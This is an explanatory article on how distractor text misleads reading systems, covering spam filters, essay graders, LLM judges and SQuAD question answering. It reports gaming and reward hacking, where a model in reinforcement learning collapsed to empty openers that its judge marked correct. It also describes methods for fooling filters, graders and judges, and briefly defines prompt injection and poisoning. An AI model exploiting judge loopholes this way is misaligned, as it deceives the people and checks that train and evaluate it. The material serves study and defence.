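# How irrelevant and nonsensical text misleads language-reading AI, and what this shows about machine understanding

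## How a reading system turns text into an answer

Computer systems that read text sometimes change their answers when someone adds words that have no bearing on the question. The added text, usually called a *distractor*, doesn't change the correct answer. It may be a sensible sentence about something else or gibberish, and a careful person would skip over it either way. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, study these failures because real inputs are full of stray text, and because a system that can be misled by a stray sentence may never have understood the passage.

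Reading systems come in several kinds. A classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A span extractor takes a question and a passage and returns a stretch of the passage as its answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested span extractors on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with an answer that appears word for word in its paragraph. A retriever takes a query and ranks the documents in a collection, as a search engine does.

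The fourth kind is the general language model, such as those behind GPT, Claude and Gemini. It writes text, and it can do the other jobs if someone phrases them as text to continue. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive remark, one can give the model a prompt that quotes the remark and ends where the verdict should come, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The example comes from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

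### Tokens, vectors and the next word

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words become one token, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. Training sets these numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vector for *sweet*, for example, is close to those for *honey* and *candy* and farther from the one for *fried*.

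Strictly defined, a language model predicts the next token. Given "So long and thanks for", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Predicting the next word can produce answers to questions because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the most likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". Developers strengthen this tendency with a later training stage called instruction tuning, which uses hundreds of thousands of questions and commands paired with suitable responses.

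### From "The capital of Germany is" to "Berlin"

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". It makes about five tokens, and so about five vectors, each with some added information about its place in the sequence. These enter a transformer, the network design that most current language models use. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a plain account of what happens next. (They treat the design as standard for GPT, Gemini and Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5.)

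Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. One type, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, works on one position at a time. MLP layers combine information already in the vector and add associated facts that training stored in their weights. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, once the vector at some position strongly represents the Golden Gate Bridge, an MLP layer can add "in San Francisco". MLP layers can likewise add information associated with Germany at the position of "Germany".

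The model predicts the next token from the last position, which here holds the word "is", but the starting vector for "is" contains nothing about Germany. Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions into the current one. A head computes a *query* from the current position and a *key* from each available position. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's content the head copies, with the shares adding up to one.

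Heads of this sort make a word's meaning depend on its context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree on the bank. The word "bank" alone could mean a financial institution, but a head resolves the ambiguity by bringing over content from "pond", nine words earlier. In the Germany sentence, heads bring content from "capital" and "Germany" to the last position, where later layers add to it.

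At the top of the stack the model compares the finished vector at the last position with every token in its vocabulary, which yields one raw score per token. These scores are the *logits*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: if token $t$ has logit $\ell_t$, then

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary held only three tokens and that the logits were 5 for "Berlin", 3 for "Munich" and 2 for "Paris". "Berlin" would get a probability of about 84%. Now raise the logit of "Munich" to 5 and leave the others alone. "Berlin" falls to about 49%, although its own score hasn't moved. So added text can hurt the right answer in two ways, by lowering its logit or by raising somebody else's.

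This procedure does not mark some tokens as evidence and others as padding. Adding "Computers are useful." before the sentence gives the model a few more positions, each with its own vector, from which heads can copy. If the model ignores them, it learned to do so in training. But in ordinary writing a sentence is usually relevant to the next one, so it would be a little surprising if the model learned to ignore irrelevant sentences perfectly.

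### Five kinds of context

Text that comes before a question can relate to it in several ways, and treating them all as the same causes confusion. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, illustrate this with the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of". Researchers had tended to call a context irrelevant if it lacked the information needed to answer. By that standard, "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", the false statement "Greece is in Asia" and the linguists' old nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" are all equally irrelevant, though one would not expect them to have the same effect.

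Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, sort contexts into five classes, and give an example of each for the Germany sentence.

| Kind of context | Text placed before "The capital of Germany is" | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains the correct answer |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Asserts a wrong answer to the same question |
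| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Gives the same type of fact about something else |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | Makes sense, but concerns another subject and offers no competing answer |
| Random | "Calculator." | An arbitrary word or short string that states nothing |

Most of the puzzling results concern irrelevant context. Kukreja and colleagues found that a remark about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin", while the sentence about Paris raised it. It is harder to see why the remark would interfere with "Berlin" than why "Munich" might.

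Related context can help by showing what kind of answer the question calls for. Niu and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia and Russian in front, the model favored "Spanish". But related text can also mislead. Jia and Liang's distractors also assert something similar about a different subject, and they cut the average score of sixteen span extractors by about half. A distractor written to closely resemble the question or its answer is called a *hard negative*, and whether it helps or misleads depends a good deal on the task. A span extractor has to take its answer from the passage, so a sentence that resembles the right one gives it a plausible wrong answer to pick.

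### Two opposite errors, and what makes a test fair

Jia and Liang distinguish two ways a system can respond wrongly to a change in its input. It can be *oversensitive*, changing its answer even though the meaning has stayed the same, or *overstable*, keeping its answer even though the meaning has changed.

An overstable system treats sentences that share most of their words as equivalent, even when they report different events. For example, it might treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent, and so answer a question about Tesla from the sentence about Tadakatsu.

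*perturber* (2026), a paper about a software tool that makes small edits to test questions, gives recent examples of oversensitivity. It lists twelve cases in which an edit turned a language model's correct answer into a wrong one, including edits as slight as a doubled space or a typo. Swapping one easily confused word for another also flipped an answer without changing the token count, so the longer token sequence that a doubled space creates can't explain every flip. Because the cases were hand-picked, they show that such flips happen but not how often. Average accuracy is also a poor guide, since the paper warns that anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the edit did nothing.

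The same system can have both faults. If it relies on the wrong features of a text, it will tend to change its answer when those features change but the meaning doesn't, and to keep the same answer when the meaning changes but those features don't.

Any such test depends on a judgement about what the right answer is after the text is changed. Jia and Liang call an altered example valid if a human would judge the stated answer to be correct for the altered text. A distractor therefore keeps an example valid if a careful human reader would still give the original answer. Adding "Computers are useful." to a passage about Germany meets this condition. Adding "The capital of Germany is Munich." may not, because a reader told to answer from the passage alone could reasonably say Munich, and it would be unfair to mark a machine wrong for giving the same answer.

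The safest way to check whether an edit preserved a text's meaning is to ask people. For *perturber*, another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, made this judgment, which is cheaper but less convincing. For *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a study of automated essay graders, two experts with more than five years' experience in language testing compared altered essays with the originals, 50 samples for each type of error, and said whether the score should change and in which direction. The condition is slightly different for essays, because the "original answer" is a score and some alterations should lower it. In most of their comments on the overstability samples, the experts wrote that they could no longer understand the altered text. A grader that leaves the score unchanged has therefore made a mistake.

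### Where misleading text gets in

Irrelevant text reaches a model most directly through its input, even when the user has typed nothing odd. Kukreja and colleagues point out that a question to a current model or agent typically arrives with retrieved passages, results from tools such as web search, and parts of earlier conversation. The operator's standing instructions, the *system prompt*, come before the user's words. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and text in that sequence can affect the answer it is writing.

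Irrelevant text can also enter through a search collection. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever picks the passages that score highest for the question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. The score measures how close a passage's vector is to the question's, not whether the passage is true or sensible. In older retrievers, the vectors are weighted word counts. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example with the query "sweet love", in which the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.078. The first document barely makes sense, but it scores higher because it contains both query words and the second contains only one. Newer retrievers use learned vectors like those inside a language model, so they can match "hard" with "difficult", but they also rank by similarity. Junk in a collection can affect the answer to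 any question for which the retriever selects it, but has no effect on other answers.

Training data is the last and slowest route by which text can affect an answer. During training, every wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, so text can influence answers long after the model has processed it. Developers train open language models mainly on Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots that each contain billions of pages. They filter out duplicates, boilerplate and toxic material, though Jurafsky and Martin describe better filtering as an open problem. Deliberately placing text in a training set or search collection to change a system's behaviour is called *poisoning*, but plenty of junk also gets in by accident.

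Two other types of misleading text reach a system in the same ways as distractors and are easy to confuse with them. One is a false statement, like the one about Munich, which gives the system bad evidence. A system that believes the statement has been misinformed, which can also happen to a person who reads perfectly well. The other is a hidden instruction, a command that an outsider plants in a web page, for example, hoping that a model will carry it out when the page becomes part of its input. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It exploits models' training to follow instructions and the fact that the user's words and the web page arrive in the same stream of tokens.

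False statements and planted commands both mislead a model through their meaning. A model has to interpret "The capital of Germany is Munich" to repeat the error in another form, and it has to interpret a planted command to obey it. "Computers are useful" also has a meaning, but it gives no reason to doubt that the capital is Berlin. If adding that sentence changes the answer anyway, the cause must be how the system processes words. Text that offers no evidence is therefore a better test of whether a system understands what it reads.

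## Filler text that misleads spam filters and automated graders

The simplest text classifiers ignore word order. They give each word a fixed weight, add up the weights of the words in a text, and compare the total with a threshold. Each word adds the same amount whatever words surround it, so one can work out by hand how a few irrelevant words will change the result.

### Spam filters that add up words

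A naive Bayes spam filter gets its weights by counting how often each word appears in mail that people have labelled as spam and in mail they have labelled as legitimate. It is "naive" because it assumes that, within each kind of mail, words turn up independently of one another. Under that assumption the evidence from separate words multiplies, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

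$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{legit}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how much of all mail is spam, and each term in the sum is the weight of one word. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and negative if it is less common.

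Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and the filter blocks any message with a total above zero. The suspicious words in a message add up to +3.0, so the filter puts the odds of spam at about 20 to 1 and blocks it. The sender then adds ten ordinary words unrelated to the offer. Each has a weight of −0.4, meaning it is about one and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Together they lower the total by 4.0 to −1.0, and the message gets through, with odds of about 2.7 to 1 that it is legitimate, even though it still contains all the suspicious words and makes the same offer. The independence assumption strengthens the effect, because the filter counts ten words from one recipe as ten separate pieces of evidence even though they tend to appear together.

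In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such "good words" a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, then tested both on 10,000 later messages to other users. The maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but it is trained directly to find the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

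| How the spammer picks the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Most common words in English (best of four word lists) | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| By sending the filter a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| By sending it more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

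Random words backfired because spammers were already using them, so the filters had learned to treat a random word as a slight sign of spam. More troubling, as the last column shows, nine well-chosen words could get spam past the maximum entropy filter, even though it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of wrongly blocked mail. Its training had given some words much larger weights, which made it more accurate on ordinary mail but also made it easier to fool once a spammer identified those words.

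The only defence Lowd and Meek found to work was retraining the filters often. Before retraining, the attacks with test messages let through 63% to 87% of the spam that naive Bayes had been blocking, and over 99% of what the other filter had been blocking. After retraining on 5,000 messages in which the spam contained added good words, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. Retraining changed the filters' weights so that the overused words no longer counted as good, but the filters had not learned to disregard irrelevant words, and a spammer could look for other good ones. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

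Learning from such mail can also make a filter classify too many messages as spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which a filter trained this way blocked more legitimate messages.

Spammers still add filler. *CSS abuse for evasion and tracking*, a 2025 report from Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes a phishing email with the invisible line "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!" Another email hid German words and phrases that didn't form coherent sentences. A follow-up from Talos, *Too salty to handle*, found that hidden irrelevant text was widespread in malicious mail. Spammers presumably have some reason to keep adding it, but that doesn't prove that it fools current filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) found that filters built on neural networks all did well on unaltered mail,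 but that words outside their vocabulary reduced their accuracy more than any other word-level change.

### Essay graders and the BABEL generator

Older essay-grading programs work similarly, but they add up features of the whole text instead of single words. Ellis Page, who developed the first one in the 1960s, used vocabulary as an example. A computer could not judge whether a student had chosen words well, but it could count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common words, and students with good diction probably use more of these.

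The dispute centres on e-rater, a grader that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses on exams such as the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists its features, which include counts of errors in grammar and usage, the rarity and length of the words, the variety of the sentences, and measures called "organization" and "development". E-rater combines these features into a score using linear regression. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, points out that the names of the last two measures overstate what they measure, because e-rater calculates them from the number of paragraph-like units in an essay and their average length.

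In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, worked with three undergraduates to build BABEL, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator. It takes up to three keywords and produces gibberish full of long, rare words in more or less grammatical sentences. They built it in four weekly meetings. On a practice website for the GRE, the automated grader e-rater gave a 6, the highest possible score, to a BABEL essay containing the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind."

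Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists scores for 38 essays: sixteen 6s, eighteen 5s and four 4s. Comments on the top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue". Length seems to have mattered a great deal. The four essays that got a 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while fourteen of the sixteen that got a 6 had at least 950. Perelman had made the long ones by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords, so the extra length was just more gibberish. On the real exam, a human also graded each essay, and a second human graded it if the first disagreed with e-rater, so a BABEL essay would not have got a 6 there.

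At ETS, Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave lower scores on some tasks, but they were still much higher than the essays deserved. The researchers then used e-rater's features to train a classifier to separate BABEL essays from students' essays, and it made no errors on 41,260 test essays. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. (The abstract gives 76, but that is the count for one of the five exam tasks.) Human graders had given 89 of the 90 a score of 1 or found them unscorable.

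The features that earned BABEL essays their high scores could also help detect them, because e-rater's formula gives higher scores for rare vocabulary even when it is rarer than any student's. The BABEL essays and the students' essays did not overlap at all on that feature, so they are easy to tell apart. The classifier can therefore recognize that an essay is unlike any student's without detecting that it makes no sense. Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure that comes a little closer to meaning, the average similarity between the vectors of all the content words in an essay. BABEL essays were less cohesive by this measure on every task, though on the task of summarizing two sources, many students' essays fell in the same range.

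Perelman replied that the classifier solves a problem nobody has, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He worries instead that students will learn to imitate BABEL by memorising rare words and padding their paragraphs. The evidence on this is mixed. In an earlier test, ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the e-rater scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Some evidence from real exams also supports his concern. In 2012 ETS researchers reported that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human graders did, and suggested that one reason might be coaching schools where students memorise long passages.

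The makers of PEG, another grading program, answered more simply that it presumes "good faith" essays by motivated writers, and that gibberish will get meaningless results (quoted by the education blog Curmudgucation, 2016). This is statistically reasonable, because weights that work for students who are trying to write well may not work for anything else. But the makers are also conceding that PEG can't tell whether an essay means anything, and relies on the writer to make sure that it does.

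Graders that use recent language models seem to handle padding better. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a grader in which GPT-5-series models pick out features of short answers about workplace and study situations, and a regression turns the features into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 original answers averaged 3.11. Restating the scenario at the end made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average, which was 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) had found that the same change moved an earlier neural grader's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale, and Walsh and Ivan say those scores rose. In Walsh and Ivan's own test, adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental did raise the average, to 3.28. They work for the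 company that runs the test, and they did not try anything like BABEL.

They gave the grader answers to the wrong questions. When the answer came from a question about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69. When the two questions concerned the same skill, it fell only to 2.38, so an answer could still earn some credit for resembling the right kind of answer. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), a report on a competition that included model graders, found a stronger version of this problem. Those graders gave fairly high scores to mismatched questions and answers on the same topic, and nonsensical answers easily misled them.

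### Language models as judges

Many developers now skip the regression and give a language model a question, a correct reference answer and a response, then ask it whether the response matches the reference. Such a *judge* can mark a test or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the responses that the judge accepts more likely.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this arrangement when a training run collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct, even though its input included the right answer. Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten nearly empty responses, some of them a blank space or a punctuation mark and others short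 openings that normally come before reasoning. They used questions from five collections, three of mathematics problems and two of more general questions.

| Judge | Nearly empty responses marked correct, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
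| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, with truncated answers added) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown any of this. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o.

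The last row shows the remedy. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 existing examples of graded responses and trained a new judge on the whole set. It almost never accepted an empty response, although none of the ten test responses had been in its training data, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. However, most of the improvement came from the 160,000 existing examples. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and was trained on those examples without the fragments, had already lowered the rate of accepting empty responses from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors, including the worst cases.

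Simpler fixes gave uneven results. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, which lowered the error rate of Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's input worked much better for mathematics. On school arithmetic problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an explanation for judges' failures that fits this result. It says the model tends to solve the question itself instead of assessing the response, which it can't do if it never sees the question. But on one of the general collections the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the full explanation.

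Results from 2026 make the explanation look even less complete. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges with 14 kinds of worthless response to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems, even though its instructions left out the question. It accepted almost none of the other responses. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same instructions, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5% of the problems. Both models were released in 2026, so newer models can be nearly immune, but not all of them are.

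Lyu and colleagues also asked which of a judge's flaws a model in training will exploit first. A worthless response is rewarded only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the rates at which these happen. If 2% of a model's responses are of some worthless kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 responses will reward about three of them. In all 12 of the main training runs where a worthless kind of response took hold, the first to do so had the highest product. Ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first in only six. The models were small, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless responses in the starting model's training data because it almost never produced them by itself.

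Spam filters, essay graders and judges all seem to fail because their scores depend on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, which researchers call a *shortcut*. Legitimate mail contains more ordinary words, good essays tend to be longer, and correct solutions often begin with a phrase that introduces a solution. This explanation fits the judges least well. It accounts for their accepting an opening phrase, but some judges also accept a lone symbol, which is not typical of correct answers, and nobody has shown why.

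The failures also differ in how much filler they require. A spammer has to add enough harmless words to outweigh the suspicious ones, and BABEL essays scored higher the longer they were, as one would expect of systems that add up features of the text. A language model used as a judge may accept a response that consists of a single character. An engineer can also read the weights of a spam filter or an older essay grader and calculate which words will help, whereas Lyu and colleagues had to try each response on each judge model and count how often it succeeded.

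## Distractor sentences in reading comprehension tests

Jia and Liang also had to try their distractors on each system to find out which would mislead it. When they published their results in September 2017, the best system on SQuAD scored 84.7 and human readers scored 91.2. These scores suggested that machines could read almost as well as people, but Jia and Liang doubted it. Other researchers had argued that a system could answer many SQuAD questions by crude matching. For example, it could answer a question that begins with "when" by finding a date near some of the question's other words. A passage often contains only one phrase that fits, so a system that did nothing else could still score well.

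These scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit. Suppose the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system returns "Broncos". Every word it returned is right, so its precision is 1, but it found only half of the right words, so its recall is 1/2. F1 combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 2/3 here, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Some of the later papers report exact match instead, a stricter measure that gives "Broncos" nothing.

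### Adversarial accuracy

The ordinary accuracy of a model $f$ is its average F1 over a set of test examples, each with a passage $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. To get its *adversarial accuracy*, one first gives every example to an adversary $A$, a procedure that alters the example and may try out alterations on the model before choosing one. If the altered example is $(p', q', a') = A(p, q, a, f)$ and there are $N$ examples, then

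$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p,q,a)} F_1\big(f(p', q'),\, a'\big)$$

The altered example must still be valid for human readers and stay close to the original. Jia and Liang met both conditions by leaving the question and answer alone and adding one sentence to the end of the passage. They avoided the middle because a new sentence there could cut a pronoun off from the noun it refers to. (They also considered the beginning, but readers expect a topic sentence there.)

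One passage used by Jia and Liang describes Peyton Manning as the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. It says the previous record holder was John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one of the better systems of the time correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

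### AddSent, which writes a sentence resembling the question

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Software changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and replaces names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
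2. The software picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had sorted answers into 26 types and chosen one fake answer for each. A person's name always gets "Jeff Dean", and the answer to the ABC question gets "Central Park".
3. About fifty hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
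4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random without testing any of them on the model.

The finished sentence is a hard negative, since it copies much of the question but gives no information about ABC. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question. In that sentence, the software had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven of the 100 had small grammatical mistakes, including "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

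### AddAny, which searches for gibberish

The other main adversary, AddAny, builds a ten-word sequence that need not be grammatical. It starts with words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English, then goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 more random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that hurts the model's performance most.

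To measure the damage, AddAny needs more than the model's final answer. Swapping one word in ten will usually leave that answer unchanged, and the search would have no way to tell whether the swap had helped. So AddAny uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer $\hat{a}$, and chooses the word that minimizes the expected score:

$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p + s,\, q)\; F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

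where $s$ is the string of ten words. A swap that moves a little probability away from the right answer now counts as progress, even if the right answer is still on top. The search makes up to six passes through the string and stops as soon as the model's top answer has no words in common with the correct one. If three passes aren't enough, it starts four more random strings and works on all of them at once.

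AddAny ends up with gibberish that contains many of the question's words. Jia and Liang also ran a version called AddCommon, which may use only the common words. Both can require thousands of trials for a single question, so Jia and Liang limited all their tests to 1,000 questions. (Later researchers found harmful strings more efficiently by using gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes in its input.)

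### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang tested two neural network designs, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, against all four adversaries. They tested each design as a single network and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. The table gives F1 scores.

| Text added to the passage | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | Human readers |
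|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | not tested |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | not tested |

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published systems that they hadn't used while developing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The ReasoNet ensemble fell from 81.1, the highest ordinary score, to 39.4. The most robust system, a single network called Mnemonic Reader, scored 46.6. They suspected that it did better because one of its layers relates distant parts of the passage to one another, which could help it gather all the evidence for the right answer.

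Most of the 13-point drop in the human score under AddSent comes from the way AddSent picks its sentence. It takes the worst result over as many as five versions, so a careless mistake on any one of them lowers the score. If someone slips at random on 3% of questions, the chance of at least one slip in five attempts is about 14%, even if no distractor ever fools them. Under AddOneSent, which gives each reader a single attempt, the human score fell by only 3.4 points.

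Jia and Liang also examined the questions that each of the four main models had answered correctly at first but got wrong under AddSent. In 96.6% of these failures, the model took its answer from the inserted sentence, compared with 27.3% for human readers. So AddSent misled the models mainly by supplying a particular wrong answer, rather than just by making the passage longer or harder to process.

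The AddAny scores are even lower, but they warrant more caution because the search fits each string to one model. Strings built to fool the single BiDAF network cut its score to 4.8 but left the BiDAF ensemble at 46.4 and the single Match-LSTM at 58.4. AddSent's sentences transferred between models much better, and those built against one model hurt the other three more than a random choice of sentence did. AddAny therefore shows that for nearly every question, some string of ten words will make a given model fail. Jia and Liang did not measure how often a model would fail on gibberish that nobody had optimized.

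### Why some questions were safe

The questions that models still got right under AddSent tended to be short. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble kept answering correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of the questions it failed. Jia and Liang attribute this to the fact that AddSent has to change at least one word of the question. If the question is "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", changing the title leaves only "wrote" in common with the distractor. A fifteen-word question loses a much smaller share of its words, so the distractor still looks like a close match.

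Exact overlap between the question and the original passage also helped the models. Four consecutive words from the question appeared verbatim in the passage in 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes, but in only 21.0% of its failures. A system that looks for the sentence most like the question would show this pattern, because the distractor always differs from the question somewhere, so a passage that repeats part of the question word for word can be a better match. If the models work this way, they were matching words when they succeeded as well as when they failed, and their successes are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear.

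### Retraining, and what the model learned instead

An obvious remedy is to train the model on passages that contain distractors. Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps of AddSent on every training example, because paying crowdworkers to polish that many sentences would have cost too much. They then trained a new BiDAF network on the original and altered examples together. It scored 70.4 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for a network trained on the original examples alone, and lost less than a point on ordinary questions.

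They then moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used a new set of fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage". The retrained network scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 scored by the network trained without distractors.

In the altered training examples, the last sentence never contained the right answer, and the wrong answers came from a list of 26. Retraining replaced the network's earlier shortcut with two others, avoiding the last sentence and avoiding listed answers such as "Jeff Dean". These were enough to do well on the altered examples, and they are much easier than working out whether a sentence is about ABC or NBC.

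*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) removed these shortcuts from the training data. Its method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage. It also uses a real answer of the same type from another SQuAD question as each fake answer, so that no particular name marks a sentence as a distractor. Wang and Bansal trained a newer, stronger version of BiDAF, with distractor examples making up a fifth of the training data. The table shows its F1 scores with the distractor in different places.

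| Distractors in the training data | At the end (AddSent) | At the start | At a random place | At the start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| AddSent | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| AddSentDiverse | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

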